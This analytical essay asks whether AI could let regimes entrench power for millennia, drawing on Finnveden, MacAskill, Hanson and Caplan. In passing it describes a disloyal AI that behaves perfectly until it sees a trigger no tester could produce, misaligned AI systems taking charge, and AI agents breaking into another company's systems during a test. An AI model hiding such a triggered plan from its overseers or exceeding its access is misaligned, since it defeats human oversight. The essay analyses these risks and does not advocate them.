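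An AI system that runs a police force has to learn new facts, and learning might change its goals even if its storage is perfect and its hardware never fails. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting such systems to a state that the regime has tested, and starting up an untouched copy of the original to rule on important questions. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares consulting the original to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the constitution meant. The regime could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders. If they reached different verdicts, something other than the original goals would be affecting the result.

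If a regime replaced its soldiers with machines that never changed sides, revolts that depended on soldiers defecting would fail. Insiders have used this way of ending a regime more than any other. With enough machines, the regime could also crush revolts that didn't depend on defection. It would have to replace its engineers as well, since they could otherwise use its dependence on them to force concessions.

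As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022, renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a decade at that rate would reduce the annual cost to between $292 and $14,600 per person. They think a dominant regime could probably manage with far less surveillance.

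That leaves foreign intervention, which they deal with by assuming a regime that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests how a country or company might gain that dominance. If growth keeps accelerating, an early lead widens even when everyone follows the same growth path. In the paper's example, the leader's economy is about 20 times the size of its rival's at one point and about 150 times one period later. A leader could also buy up minerals and sites for power stations before others realised their value. Alternatively, the major powers might agree to a world government to manage dangerous technologies, and AI systems could keep enforcing that agreement even after everyone who signed it came to regret it.

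A regime might become permanent at home without dominating the world. MacAskill notes that if defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely. This matters most for a single government, because a dictator who could never conquer a neighbour might still be safe from invasion.

### Rulers who quarrel or change their minds

Rulers with loyal machines would not need the cooperation of army officers, but the people who command the machines could still turn on one another. If six ministers and company executives jointly control an automated army, each has reason to fear the other five. Svolik traces such conflicts to the absence, in dictatorships, of an independent authority that can enforce a bargain between a ruler and his allies. AI might provide one. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "treaty bots" that could enforce agreements between countries,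 and the same idea could work inside a ruling group. But the group's members would have to agree on terms before there was anything to stop them from cheating, and each would want proof that the AI was not secretly loyal to another member.

A single ruler has no partners to quarrel with but can still change their mind. According to a reader quoted in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan blames the fall of communism on a loss of nerve among Stalin's successors, ending with Mikhail Gorbachev. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might choose to give up power, but he thinks this is less likely than one might hope, because dictators never have to listen to opposing arguments and are more likely than most people to be sadistic or narcissistic.

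In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects more broadly that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. People's values change during their lives. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and even software changes and decays. The reply is that a regime could restore its AI from a backup, which nobody can do with a city.

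A ruler who used AI to preserve a regime would have to decide whether anyone may amend the AI's instructions. If the ruler can, a change of heart or a persuasive adviser could still end the regime. If nobody can, a mistake in the original wording would bind the ruler along with everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could never change. That reluctance is an obstacle, but a single ruler who was fanatical enough could overcome it.

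### Rivals, accidents and disobedient machines

The argument for permanence depends on the absence of serious rivals more than it first appears to. The surest way to prevent an AI system's goals from drifting is to stop exposing it to anything new, and Finnveden and colleagues say a very cautious regime could halt philosophy, technology and social change. Only a regime without rivals could do that safely. Japan almost entirely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime with rivals would have to keep improving its AI and make sure each new, more capable version was still loyal. Hanson doubts that any one power will get far enough ahead of the others to avoid this.

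Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that one permanently wrecks civilisation this century. At that rate, a regime would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million. They expect an AI-run state to do better, since AI systems would not catch diseases and the state could store enough energy to last years without sunlight.

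They are less sure about hacking, because an attack that would damage one part of a divided world might bring down a centralised one. Keeping many copies of a system protects it from random faults but doesn't help much here, since a flaw that lets an attacker into one copy probably lets the attacker into all of them.

The argument also depends on AI systems doing what the regime wants. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can move across borders, multiply and break the law, and secret police cannot frighten them into obedience. This is a plausible worry for a dictator, given that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in the summer of 2026.

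Finnveden and colleagues agree that nobody has solved alignment, but they argue that a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do, because it could settle for human-level systems, ban more capable ones and spend years studying each design. Even then, a disloyal system might behave perfectly until it saw a signal that it could recognise but no tester could produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Behavioural tests would never reveal the plan, so the regime would have to supervise the system constantly or learn to read its internal workings.

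If alignment failed, Finnveden and colleagues think the most likely result is that misaligned AI systems would end up in charge. In that case the dictator would lose power, but citizens would not get their courts and elections back.

### From decades to millennia

Concentrated power has lasted for decades without advanced AI, so there is precedent for claims that it could last that long with AI. Soviet rule lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through two successions. A person could easily live an entire life under either regime. AI that replaced some informers and monitored the remaining officers could help a similar regime last longer, even if the AI made mistakes and the regime still had foreign rivals.

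Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues later supplied much of the missing detail. They are confident that a regime could preserve information and, once dominant, fend off disruption. They are less confident about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability there, but can't show that they have ruled out every cause of change. Their case that very long rule is possible is respectable, but no design for it has a track record of millennia, and nobody can test a thousand-year design before relying on it.

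MacAskill proposes a way that a regime could extend its rule from decades to millennia, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A regime that is secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, it has a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven stages, which take it past 1,000 years. If it instead had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade, and those odds never improved, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 38,000.

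The argument that concentrated power could become permanent rests entirely on the assumption that each stage gives a regime twice as much time as the one before. Past autocrats also gained time by purging rivals and packing courts, but a successor could waste what they had gained. AI would have to make those gains cumulative, and whether it could depends on alignment, meaning whether the AI would reliably pursue the goals it was given.

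80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of a stable totalitarian regime arising in roughly the next century at less than 1 per cent. It also cites Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. The two estimates are closer than they look, because 5 per cent spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5 per cent per century. Both are guesses and therefore weak evidence, and 80,000 Hours describes its own as a highly simplified calculation.

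### What permanence does to the stakes

Caplan observed that if totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived, they probably don't count as a global catastrophic risk. The expected loss depends heavily on how long such a regime would last. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of losing accountable government for ten years. The expected loss is 0.2 years. If accountable government would be lost for 1,000 years, the same 2 per cent chance means an expected loss of 20 years, a hundred times as much. Someone who cared only about the next 50 years would count an expected loss of one year, which is still five times the loss in the ten-year case.

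Recoverable and permanent breakdowns also call for different kinds of caution. A country can learn from a breakdown that it recovers from, as Hungary may now be doing. It can reasonably tolerate some risk of one if it watches for trouble and keeps the means of repair, such as independent courts and newspapers. Nobody could use the lessons of a permanent breakdown, so safeguards would have to come first, and people should accept more false alarms to get them. By this standard, a government should settle who can command an automated army before deploying one, but it can correct a chatbot's wrong answers about polling stations as people notice them.

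A regime can count as permanent without being impossible to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse would treat a stable totalitarian world government as a grand challenge even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. Hysteresis alone only makes checks harder to restore, and people may still restore them within a lifetime.

High stakes can also make people accept dangerous remedies. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government and so lead to the totalitarianism he feared. Hanson raises a similar objection to MacAskill's hope for a long period of global reflection before humanity commits to any values. He argues that a central power strong enough to hold back competition for that long might lock in its own values. 80,000 Hours sees a trade-off, since controlling dangerous technologies may require strong international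 institutions, and says it doesn't know how to strike the balance. Dividing command of military AI among several officials avoids much of this problem, because it makes permanent rule harder without creating a new body that could impose it.
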